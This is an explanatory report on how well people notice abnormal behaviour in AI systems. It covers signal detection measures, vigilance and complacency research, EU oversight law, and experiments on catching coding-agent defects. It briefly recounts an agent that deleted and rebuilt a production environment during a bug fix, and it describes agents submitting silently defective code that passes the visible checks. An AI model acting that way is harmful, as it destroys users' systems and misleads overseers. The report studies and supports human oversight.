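# How well people notice abnormal behaviour in deployed AI systems, and what model updates do to their sense of normal

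## What does it mean to notice that an AI system is behaving abnormally?

People who supervise an AI system or use one every day form a sense of how it normally behaves. They rely on that sense to decide which outputs to trust, which to check and when to stop the system. Researchers who study human oversight of AI examine how often people catch departures from normal behaviour and how often they raise false alarms. Model updates complicate this because companies often replace or adjust the models behind their products and do not always tell the people who monitor them.

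Suppose a software engineer has spent eight months supervising a coding agent, a program built on a language model that edits files and runs commands to complete a task. The agent has nearly always run the project's tests before proposing a change, kept its edits small and asked before deleting anything. One morning it rewrites a whole module to fix a one-line bug and skips the tests. Her response should depend on the cause. If the agent is broken, perhaps because a tool it depends on has failed, she should stop work and report a fault. If the supplier has switched to a new model that routinely makes large rewrites, she should relearn what to expect. If the agent hasn't changed and this is something it does once in fifty sessions, she should probably just run the task again.

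Abnormal behaviour can have worse consequences than a messy edit. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) gives a second-hand account of a December 2025 incident at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. A coding agent was assigned a routine bug fix, but it deleted and rebuilt the production environment and caused a 13-hour outage. Bollinger and colleagues hold that the system was working as designed. If so, a search for malfunctions would have found nothing, and a person watching could only have objected that this was a strange way to fix a bug.

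### The terms

An *operator* is anyone responsible for watching an AI system's behaviour during use, from a professional monitor to a user who approves an agent's work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight more narrowly, as a deliberate activity for which organisations must designate and train people. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how, in practice, agents ask their users for permission as they work, so the person trying to get a job done is also the person overseeing it. The wider definition covers both groups, so we need to check who took part in each experiment, since few have tested trained monitors.

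A *baseline* is what an operator has learned to expect of a system when it works normally. The engineer's baseline includes small edits and tests before every change. It also includes some sense of the *error boundary*, the line between the cases a model gets right and those it gets wrong. She may have learned that the agent handles web forms well but makes mistakes with time zones, so she spends more of her checking time on time zones. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, use the phrase "domain of competence" for the inputs a model can handle. They warn that people who cannot tell when to trust a model and when to override it may defer to it too much.

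An *anomaly* is behaviour outside the system's normal range, whether or not it does harm. An agent that suddenly writes much better code is behaving anomalously, while one that has always mishandled time zones is behaving normally when it does so again. Onnes (2022), in *Monitoring AI systems*, separates normal behaviour, which one can describe from past data, from *intended behaviour*, which also has to meet the expectations of people in a particular setting. Operators mostly care about intended behaviour, but watching a system for months teaches them what is usual. If the system has been wrong in the same way from the start, its normal behaviour can differ from its intended behaviour without anyone noticing.

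A *silent update* is a change, large or small, to a model, its settings or its surrounding software that nobody tells operators about. *Baseline drift* is a growing mismatch between the operator's baseline and the system's actual normal behaviour, caused by a change in either.

### Three causes of a mismatch

An operator may find a system's behaviour strange because the system has changed, the work has changed, or their own sense of what is normal has changed.

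Besides replacing the model, a supplier can change the system by rewriting the instructions sent with every request, reducing the computation the model spends on a task, or removing a tool. These changes can all look alike to the engineer.

The work can change while the system stays the same. Onnes gives the example of a system that recommends treatments, trained on data from several hospitals. When a single hospital uses it, the system may need to adjust its recommendations to that hospital's protocols, so good performance there differs from good performance in training. In the engineer's case, her team may have moved to an older project whose tests take an hour and often time out. The agent would always have given up on tests that timed out, but she had never seen it run any that did.

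The operator's standard can also change while everything else stays the same. After a bad week, the engineer may object to rewrites she would have accepted in spring, and she may accept almost anything after a long run of good results. Bollinger and colleagues, drawing partly on 14 expert interviews, report that as agents prove useful, operators review outputs less critically, lose track of what the agents have done and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. This is informed opinion rather than measurement, though experiments outside AI have found that people's standards can drift while the things they judge stay the same.

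One way to separate these causes is for the engineer to keep an old task, with a record of what the agent did and what she thought of the result. If she gives the agent the same task today and it behaves differently, that points towards a change in the system. If it behaves as before, she should suspect the new work or her own judgement, which she can check by judging the old record again and comparing her two verdicts. However, a single rerun proves very little with a language model.

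### Why a language model's normal behaviour is hard to learn

Many older AI systems always return the same answer to the same input. Onnes defines a learning system as one whose output for a given input can differ from one occasion to the next, which happens when someone updates, retrains or otherwise changes the model. This would give operators a convenient test, because a different answer to the same input would mean that the system had changed.

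A language model can give different outputs for the same request even when nothing has changed, so a different output does not by itself show that the system is behaving abnormally. The model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the software around it usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A different word early on can lead an agent to open a different file first and then follow a different plan. The operator therefore has to learn a range of behaviours and roughly how often each occurs, which takes many more observations than learning a single fixed response.

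Suppose the agent skips the tests in 10% of sessions, and a silent update raises this to 20%. The engineer watches ten sessions and sees two skips. She would see two or more skips in ten sessions about 26% of the time under the old model and about 62% of the time under the new one. Two skips are therefore some evidence of a change, but an operator who raised an alarm at that point would be wrong quite often. The change is much easier to detect over a hundred sessions, where the old model would skip the tests about 10 times, give or take 3, and the new one about 20 times. But the engineer would need to have counted skips both before and after the update.

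More generally, Gaube and colleagues write that signals from AI systems may drift over time or emerge only at aggregate levels. Partly for this reason, they distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one AI-generated report, from systemic oversight, such as a designer watching for drift across many tasks. A person who approves one action at a time may not have the data to detect a modest shift.

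Knowing that an output is unlikely does little to show whether it is abnormal. Onnes points out that the more possible outcomes there are, the less probable each one is, so an improbable case need not be an outlier. For example, almost every page of code an agent writes is one it has never written before. On most days an operator will see the agent do something new, and they have to work out which of the new things matter.

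Mitchell and colleagues add two practical obstacles. The first is that open-ended outputs, such as long texts or code, often have no single correct answer to check against. The second is that agents produce intermediate steps faster than users can properly review them, and repeated requests for permission lead to "approval fatigue", where users stop paying close attention to what they approve. An operator can't build a baseline of an agent's normal behaviour without looking closely at what it does.

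### Hits, misses and false alarms

Abnormal and normal sessions can look alike, so an operator's ability to notice abnormal behaviour is best judged by how well they tell the two apart on average. Signal detection theory is psychology's standard tool for measuring this. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, recommend it for any area of psychology in which people must discriminate between two types of stimuli. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose it for people who look for errors in AI outputs, and Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring as a signal detection task.

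If a session is anomalous, the operator either reports it (a hit) or lets it pass (a miss). If a session is normal, the operator either reports it (a false alarm) or lets it pass (a correct rejection). The *hit rate* is the share of anomalous sessions that the operator reports, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of normal sessions that the operator reports.

Neither rate means much alone. An operator who flags everything has a hit rate of 100%. The theory deals with this by assuming that each session gives the observer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Normal sessions give varying amounts, spread in a bell curve around zero. Anomalous sessions give amounts spread in an equally wide bell curve around some higher value, and the distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is the *sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"). The observer raises an alarm whenever the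 evidence passes a threshold. Working back from the two rates gives the formula, which the University of Birmingham's notes on detection theory also carry:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the matching position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of zero means the observer cannot tell anomalies from normal cases.

The threshold has its own measure, the *criterion*: how much evidence an observer needs before reporting an anomaly. The usual formula places it relative to the midpoint between the two curves:

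c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A positive c means that someone is reluctant to raise an alarm, and a negative c means that they are quick to raise one. An operator with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% has a d′ of 0.84 − (−1.64), or about 2.5, and a c of about 0.4. This operator is fairly good at telling abnormal behaviour from normal behaviour, and slightly reluctant to raise an alarm.

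The distinction matters for any attempt to help operators. A warning to "be more careful" may only lower the criterion, which increases both hits and false alarms. Better training or a better display ought to raise sensitivity (d′). If a study reports only the hit rate, readers cannot tell which of the two changed.

Even a sharp observer runs into trouble when anomalies are rare. *Prevalence* is the share of cases that are in fact anomalous. Take 1,000 sessions of which 10 are anomalous, and the operator just described:

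| | Operator raises an alarm | Operator lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 anomalous sessions | 8 hits | 2 misses |
| 990 normal sessions | about 50 false alarms | about 940 correct rejections |

She raises about 58 alarms, of which 8 are real, or about one in seven. If 100 of the 1,000 sessions were anomalous and her hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, nearly two in three alarms would be real. If only one session were anomalous, about one in sixty would be. Percent correct doesn't show how well she detects anomalies either. She judges about 95% of sessions correctly, but a colleague who never raised an alarm would score 99% while missing every anomaly.

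She could become more cautious, but that has a drawback. In the next table, her d′ and the 10 anomalies in 1,000 sessions stay the same, and only her criterion changes.

| Criterion c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Anomalies caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 11% | 9 | about 106 | 1 in 13 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 5% | 8 | about 50 | 1 in 7 |
| 1.0 | 60% | 1.2% | 6 | about 12 | 1 in 3 |

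Which row is best depends on how much harm a miss does and how long an alarm takes to investigate. Hendrycks and colleagues call for automatic anomaly detectors that combine high recall (another name for the hit rate) with few false alarms, because too many false alarms cause alarm fatigue in the people who receive them. The same arithmetic applies to a human observer, but it probably overstates how well people do, because it assumes an 80% hit rate however rare the anomalies are. In experiments on rare faults, people miss a larger share of the faults as they become rarer.

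The framework has limits that matter especially for AI systems. Computing the rates requires knowing which sessions were anomalous. Researchers know this in an experiment because they planted the faults, but in ordinary use often nobody does. Someone also has to define the normal range beforehand. Langer and colleagues point out a similar requirement for unfair outputs, where one has to choose a standard of fairness before measuring how well people detect unfairness. A low d′ is also not always the operator's fault. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring requires that the relevant information be available and that the person detect it and interpret it correctly. If the engineer's screen never shows whether the agent ran the tests, she will do badly at noticing that it stopped, however vigilant she is.

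### What European law asks of operators

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes detecting anomalies part of the human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply a high-risk system so that the people assigned to oversee it can understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". These people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and to override the system or bring it to a safe halt. All of these requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

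Performance can only be unexpected to someone who has expectations, so on a natural reading of "unexpected performance", the duty depends on overseers having an accurate baseline. The article gives no guidance on how they should acquire one or keep it current when the system changes.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. For the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples of these uses. For AI in products already covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their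 design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A coding agent doing ordinary software work would normally fall outside both groups.

Article 14 sets no detection rate, no limit on false alarms and no time within which an overseer must notice a problem. Its only numerical requirement is that at least two people separately verify a remote biometric identification match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation? (2025)* concludes that traditional compliance tests cannot easily deal with oversight, unlike matters such as documentation, cybersecurity and the accuracy of outputs, where regulators can define standards and thresholds. Signal detection theory suggests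 one reason. A required hit rate alone would be useless, since an overseer could reach 100% by stopping every session. A workable rule would need both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, and setting either would first require some agreement on what counts as an anomaly in the system concerned.

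## Why do people who are watching for rare faults miss them?

People miss a larger share of faults as a watch goes on, as faults become rarer, as they come to rely on the system and as they become less familiar with work they no longer do themselves. The fixed hit rate assumed in the first table above is therefore unrealistic. Psychologists have studied these effects since the 1940s, but most of their participants watched dials, radar screens or simulated cockpits, so the studies alone don't show how far the effects apply to people watching AI systems.

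### Long watches

In the classic test, devised by the British psychologist Norman Mackworth, observers watched a pointer step around a blank clock face and reported the occasional double step. He also tested people on a simulated radar display. According to *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*, their detection accuracy fell markedly within the first 30 minutes, and many later experiments have replicated the result. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*, and it occurs even when targets aren't very rare. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, 56 people watched a stream of images and reported those that stayed on screen slightly longer than the rest. These targets made up 10% to 20% of the images, and detection still declined over time.

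Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) note in *Beyond detection rate* that the detection rate alone cannot show whether sensitivity or the criterion has changed. Researchers disagree about how much each contributes to missed faults. In 2016 the psychologists Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that much of the apparent loss of sensitivity is an artefact, because vigilance tasks produce so few false alarms that the false-alarm rate has no room to fall.

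Suppose an observer's true d′ stays at 4, but their criterion rises. Their hit rate drops from 88% to 76%, and their false-alarm rate drops from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 2,000. If each half of the session has 100 normal cases, the experimenter will most likely count no false alarms in either half. With fewer hits and the same number of false alarms, the experimenter will calculate that d′ fell by about 0.5, even though it did not change.

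According to *The vigilance decrement*, a historical review, Thomson and colleagues tested their argument by asking people to respond to words for four-legged creatures. For one group, some of the other words named creatures without four legs, which invited false alarms. When the researchers compared responses to only the targets and these lures, the rise in criterion remained but the loss of sensitivity disappeared. Fraulini (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al*, objects that this kind of experiment is unsuitable for measuring either change.

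Later studies added a third possibility, that people's attention sometimes lapses completely. These studies plotted how often people respond against how strong the signal is. A higher criterion shifts this curve sideways, lower sensitivity flattens its slope, and lapses of attention lower its top, because an inattentive person misses even obvious signals. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, found evidence of all three changes in 99 young adults. But *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, with 356 participants, found changes in criterion and lapses but not in sensitivity, even though its fast, noisy display was designed to encourage a loss of sensitivity. *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*, a closely related online study, found no strong evidence either way on sensitivity. The criterion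 shift and the lapses therefore look well established, while the loss of sensitivity remains in doubt.

Lapses of attention can also look like a loss of sensitivity. If the operator with a hit rate of 80%, a false-alarm rate of 5% and a d′ of 2.5 stops attending to one session in five, her hit rate falls to 64% and her false-alarm rate to 4%. Her d′ drops to about 2.1, even though she discriminates as well as before whenever she is paying attention. Asking her to report weaker suspicions would not help her catch faults in the sessions she isn't watching.

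The cause of the decrement is less clear. The most popular explanation is that sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) calls that theory qualitative and vague at best, and proposes a computational model. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports another view, that motivation and effort lead people to adopt a more conservative criterion.

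### Rare targets

Making targets rarer causes people to miss a larger share of them, even in a short task. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues studied this *low-prevalence effect* in visual search, where people look for a target in a cluttered image, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag.

Part of the explanation is a shift in criterion, which can be quite reasonable. If misses and false alarms cost the same, signal detection theory gives the criterion that minimises the total number of errors:

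c = ln[(1 − prevalence) / prevalence] / d′

For an observer with a d′ of 2.5, the formula gives these results:

| Prevalence | Best criterion c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 89% | 11% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 64% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 1.8 | 28% | 0.1% |

At 1% prevalence, an observer who only wanted to be right as often as possible would miss nearly three-quarters of the anomalies. But a miss usually does more harm than a false alarm. If it did 99 times as much harm, the best criterion at 1% prevalence would be zero again. People who adjust to how often faults occur, without allowing for the harm they do, will be too reluctant to raise an alarm.

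People also stop searching too soon. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that rare targets make this more likely. A searcher who stops early gets no evidence from the unexamined part of the image, so their measured sensitivity may fall too. Smith and colleagues add that automatic cues can make people stop early, because a person who sees one highlighted target may assume that the software has found them all.

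One experiment gives some reason for optimism about trained people. Its data came from 36 active-duty military personnel formally trained to find threats in sonar images of the sea floor. They stayed awake for more than 24 hours and worked with software that highlighted possible targets, sometimes wrongly. Their detection accuracy with the software held steady as they tired, but their confidence became a less reliable guide to whether they were right. They worked without the software in only one session, while they were alert, so the experiment cannot show how far the software protected them from fatigue.

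### Steady automation

*Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less than one should. The best-known demonstration is in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), which reports two experiments with 40 people in total. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in detail what appears to be the first experiment, with 24 non-pilots aged 19 to 43.

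Each participant did three jobs at once on a simulated flight display. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks to keep two of them at a set level, and supervised an automated system that monitored four temperature and pressure gauges. In every 10-minute block, 16 gauge faults occurred at unpredictable times. When the automation detected one, a red light came on and the computer corrected it within four seconds. When the automation missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had 10 seconds to notice the fault and press the right key. The experimenters told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but warned them that the automation was not completely reliable.

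For half of the constant-reliability group, the automation caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block, and for the other half it caught 9. For the variable-reliability group, it alternated between those two levels every 10 minutes. There were twelve blocks across four sessions, and the experimenters switched the automation off for the last two.

The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but the variable group did better in all eleven later blocks. After the fourth block it caught more than 80% of the automation's misses, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, report a detection rate of over 70% when participants in the 1993 study did the gauge task by hand. The constant group improved once the automation stopped working, but never caught up with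 the variable group.

Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", in which a person forms a view of something on first meeting it and each similar encounter reinforces that view. Someone who sees the automation perform the same way block after block has no reason to revise their first impression or keep checking, whereas someone who sees it do well and then badly stays unsure of it.

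Other explanations fit the data less well. The groups responded equally fast, so the variable group did not gain accuracy by responding more slowly. The number of faults doesn't seem to explain the result either, since people in the constant group who had seven faults to catch per block did not do significantly better than those who had two. But with 24 people spread across the conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) cites other research in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable.

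The second experiment removed the joystick and fuel tasks, and people who had only the gauges to supervise detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied. Merritt and colleagues accordingly describe complacency as a shift of attention towards the work a person does by hand. They cite eye-tracking studies in which people who missed automation failures had looked less at the relevant part of the screen. However, the constant group in the 1992 account did no better at the joystick or fuel tasks than the variable group, so any attention it saved on the gauges did not measurably help with those tasks.

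In signal detection terms, someone who rarely looks at a gauge gets little evidence from it, which should lower their measured sensitivity. Someone who expects the automation to be right may also raise their criterion. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. Practice with deliberate failures is different, and a later section covers it.

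### Losing touch with the work

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, is the classic account of a deeper problem. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to supervise the automation and take over when it fails. Doing this well takes skill and detailed knowledge of the process, which people gain by doing the job and seeing the results. Automation takes away that practice. The first supervisors can use what they learned as manual operators, but later ones may never have learned it. The remaining work may also be harder, since the automation handles routine cases and leaves the unusual ones to the supervisor. Bainbridge argues that the most successful automation, which rarely needs help, may require the greatest investment in training.

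Researchers call the resulting difficulties the *out-of-the-loop problem*. They often describe it as a loss of *situation awareness*, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Gouraud and colleagues cite research in which air traffic controllers were poor at detecting conflicts between aircraft when they passively watched recorded traffic. Losing situation awareness should lower sensitivity, because an operator may see the relevant information without recognising that it is abnormal. Gouraud and colleagues describe monitoring as comparing what one sees with references learned earlier. An operator whose baseline is out of date may therefore compare carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion.

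Short spells of supervision may do little harm to manual performance. In another experiment in the 1992 report, 24 young adults alternated 10-minute blocks of manual and automated work. Parasuraman and colleagues found no lasting decline in performance when people returned to manual control, though participants who supervised an automated task reported only 25% to 50% of its small deviations, depending on the task. Bainbridge's argument concerns months and years, so an experiment this short cannot test it.

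### Mind wandering and reduced alertness

An operator's mind can wander even when they have no other task. Gouraud and colleagues (2017) report estimates that people spend between 24% and 60% of their time thinking about something other than what they are doing. They also describe a simulator study in which pilots' minds wandered more under higher levels of automation, when the pilots did not need to interact with the system. The pilots could have used the time to plan the rest of the flight, but tended to think about unrelated things.

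If complacency makes people's minds wander, they should wander more when the automation is reliable. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, tested that prediction on 16 volunteers from ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, none of whom knew the simulator. Each supervised an autopilot that steered a drone around obstacles. The autopilot chose the wrong side in 27 of 67 encounters in one session and in only 5 in the other. About every two minutes, the volunteers answered a questionnaire on what they had been thinking about.

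People trusted the more reliable autopilot more, but their minds did not wander more often with it. Unrelated thoughts rose over time, from 30% of reports in the first 10 minutes to 47% in the last 10. During such thoughts people had smaller pupils, blinked more and rated the task as less demanding, which suggests that they had partly disengaged from it.

Participants still caught most of the errors, about 87% when there were 27 and 92% when there were 5. The display put an orange circle around an obstacle when a collision threatened, so these figures are weak evidence of how well people detect faults that come without a warning. Too few errors occurred close to a questionnaire to show whether participants missed more of them when their minds were wandering.

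Disengaging from a task may also differ from becoming less alert. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, tried to separate the two by tracking the eyes of 12 volunteers aged 24 to 31. For about 90 minutes, the volunteers watched a simplified aircraft display of altitude, speed, heading and flap position, and judged whether each autopilot change followed a simple rule. The wait between changes ranged from 8 to 92 seconds. The researchers used longer waits to encourage disengagement, and time spent on the task to reduce alertness.

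After longer waits, people had moved their eyes less and held each gaze for longer. As the session went on, they blinked more often and for longer, and each gaze became shorter. Long waits also slowed their responses. Accuracy averaged 90% and showed no clear change with the wait or the time on task. But this figure excludes trials in which people gave no response, which could include changes they failed to notice, so it does not show that detection stayed steady.

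The eye patterns are far from reliable enough for a practical alarm. A program that used them to predict whether the next response would be fast or slow was right at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Experienced operators at work

Laboratory volunteers may use a system for an hour or two, while people at work may use one for years. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed 21 British railway signallers, each with at least five years' experience of software that sets routes for trains. The researchers recorded each signaller's activity every five seconds for 90 minutes.

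The signallers still spent an average of 48% of their time monitoring and 9% intervening, and nobody left the workstation for as long as three minutes. They often sat back and watched loosely, then sat up and concentrated when they expected to have to step in. Balfe and colleagues suggest that this could be an effective way to save effort while staying aware of the system. Since the software did not show which route it would set next, the signallers had to judge from experience when to intervene.

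Understanding was the strongest factor in this study, whereas laboratory studies usually find that trust depends most on how reliable and competent the automation is. Signallers who intervened less were more likely to say that they understood how the software worked and why it made its decisions, and they rated its reliability higher. The analysis compared small groups drawn from 19 signallers on 19 questionnaire statements, so some of the differences could be due to chance. Signallers who understand the software may intervene less because they know when it will cope. But the study measured trust and behaviour and did not count missed faults, so it cannot confirm that these signallers catch more of the software's mistakes.

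### From gauges to AI agents

An engineer supervising a coding agent has much in common with the constant-reliability group. She has other work to do, the agent usually succeeds, and a message that all tests have passed can mislead her just as the green light misled them. These similarities are a good reason to expect complacency, but we can't infer from them how often she will miss a fault.

An operator can see at a glance whether a gauge's pointer has left its normal range. The engineer has to read the code, work out what it does and compare that with what she asked for before she can tell that an agent has mishandled time zones. She is most likely to miss *silent defects*, which pass the visible checks and show only on closer inspection. People in the 1993 study detected failures very efficiently when they had nothing else to do, but the engineer might miss a silent defect even when she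 gives the work her full attention.

The engineer's feedback also differs from that in the gauge experiment, where the pointer returned to the centre as soon as a participant caught a fault. She may not learn about a silent defect for weeks, if ever. Varying reliability probably kept the participants alert because they could see when the automation was doing worse. If the engineer can't see an agent's extra mistakes, variation in its reliability might not make her more careful.

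The vigilance decrement may apply less directly to an engineer reviewing finished code, who can slow down, reread it or run another test. In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, people saw 40 trials a minute, whether or not they were ready. A professional monitor watching a live stream of agent actions has less freedom to slow down or recheck, and is closer to Mackworth's observers.

Faults were also far more common in the laboratory. Participants in the 1993 study had at least two to catch every 10 minutes, whereas the engineer may go weeks without a serious one. The low-prevalence effect suggests that she would miss a larger share. Estimating how large a share requires experiments with people supervising AI agents, which the next section examines.

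Finally, the gauges had a fixed normal range, so everyone could agree on what counted as a fault. An agent's work is more open-ended, and two competent engineers may disagree about whether a large rewrite is abnormal. In some apparent misses, therefore, the operator may have seen the behaviour and considered it normal. The railway signallers are a closer comparison, because they too had to learn what the software would usually do before they could tell when to step in.

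## How many faults do people catch when they supervise current AI systems?

In recent experiments, people checking an AI system's work usually caught between a quarter and two-thirds of its mistakes. Testers who approved an agent's commands one after another caught only about one dangerous command in seven. In most of these studies, participants encountered mistakes far more often than the engineer would in a normal week, so the low-prevalence effect could make detection worse in everyday use. But people may also check more carefully when a mistake would have real consequences.

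### Programmers checking a coding agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, ran the experiment closest to the engineer's situation. Their 36 participants were aged 19 to 35 and knew at least basic Python. Each used a coding agent to complete six short tasks, such as merging overlapping class times or working out members' bills. The agent wrote its code straight into the file, and participants could then read it, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent about it. The code had to pass automatic checks before participants could hand in a task, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

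The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another, and code that visibly failed for the third. Unlike the silent defects, the visible failures made the checks fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done.

Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in round one (28%) and in 18 of 35 in round two (51%). The first figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use, because by round two people had seen that code could pass the checks and still be wrong. One participant failed a task they thought they had done well, suspected a trap in the questions, and checked more thoroughly from then on. The first figure is still imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 44%, because it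 comes from only 36 people.

Some defects were also much harder to find than others:

| What the agent got wrong | Caught | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Merged back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Dropped people who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Kept a machine's first status reading instead of its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Kept a member's first-listed waiting-list request instead of their earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
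| Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The average could easily have been very different with six other defects. Confidence hardly varied with difficulty, and participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 on 34 of the 43 defects they missed. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, at least for comparing tasks done by the same person. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point higher on the one they caught.

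People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They must have spent some of the extra time repairing the defect, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent looking. They were also not typing for 62% of their time on tasks where they caught the defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it, perhaps because they had stopped to read and think. Eye movements, heart rate and breathing did not reliably predict who would catch a defect.

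Participants with more Python skill resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. For this kind of fault, skill at the task seems to help more than experience with agents.

Nearly everyone did some checking of their own. Participants relied entirely on the required checks in only 6 of the 43 misses. In 23, they made a generic check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code. In 5, they tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In another 5, they produced output that exposed the defect but didn't see what it meant. In the last 4, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

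The billing task shows why generic checks fail. The agent had ignored refunds, but the supplied example and even a careful test of cancelled charges would still have given the right answer. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed the fault at once, because the balance should be zero.

In signal detection terms, most of these misses seem to result from a lack of evidence rather than a high criterion. In 34 of the 43, the participant never produced anything that could have revealed the defect, so being more willing to raise an alarm would not have helped much. But the detection rates have no matching false-alarm rate for the correct code, so we can't convert them to a d′.

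Several participants said that a visible failure made them check later tasks more carefully, but the effect may wear off quickly. People caught 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. This would fit the research on complacency if one correct result is enough to restore people's trust.

The 9.1% figure comes from only six people, and one more catch would have doubled it. The two groups also had different tasks, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. Overall, people caught about four in ten silent defects whether the visible failure in that round came before or after. That comparison is also harder to interpret because everyone in round two had already seen a visible failure in round one. Dissanayake and colleagues call their evidence for a short-lived effect suggestive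 rather than conclusive.

### Experiments that also counted false alarms

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) report both rates needed to calculate d′. They asked 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, to judge assertions written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a program's result breaks a stated rule. About half the assertions were wrong.

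The programmers rejected 49.0% of the wrong assertions and 26.1% of the correct ones. That gives a d′ of about 0.6 and a criterion of about 0.3, so they were poor at telling the two apart and somewhat inclined to accept assertions. If only one assertion in ten had been wrong and both rates had stayed the same, about one in six of the assertions they rejected would have been wrong.

Participants took an average of 123 seconds when they caught a wrong assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. They didn't have to repair anything, so this is better evidence that detection takes time than the longer task times in *Looks Fine to Me*. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Comments explaining the assertions didn't improve results overall, and comments that left out part of the rule made people more confident than having no comment.

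Unlike Dissanayake and colleagues, Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that Python skill predicted accuracy. Difficulty again varied widely. For one function, 92% of people recognised the correct assertion but only 10% recognised the wrong one, while for another the figures were 18% and 82%. The assertions came from old models, and newer models' mistakes may be easier or harder to spot.

People reviewing an agent's work can also look at how it reached its answer. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested this with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Twelve employees of a large technology firm each reviewed nine finished tasks, six of which had wrong answers, using three different summaries of the agent's work. They recognised wrong answers as wrong 39%, 52% or 65% of the time, depending on the summary, and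 correct answers as correct 83% to 100% of the time.

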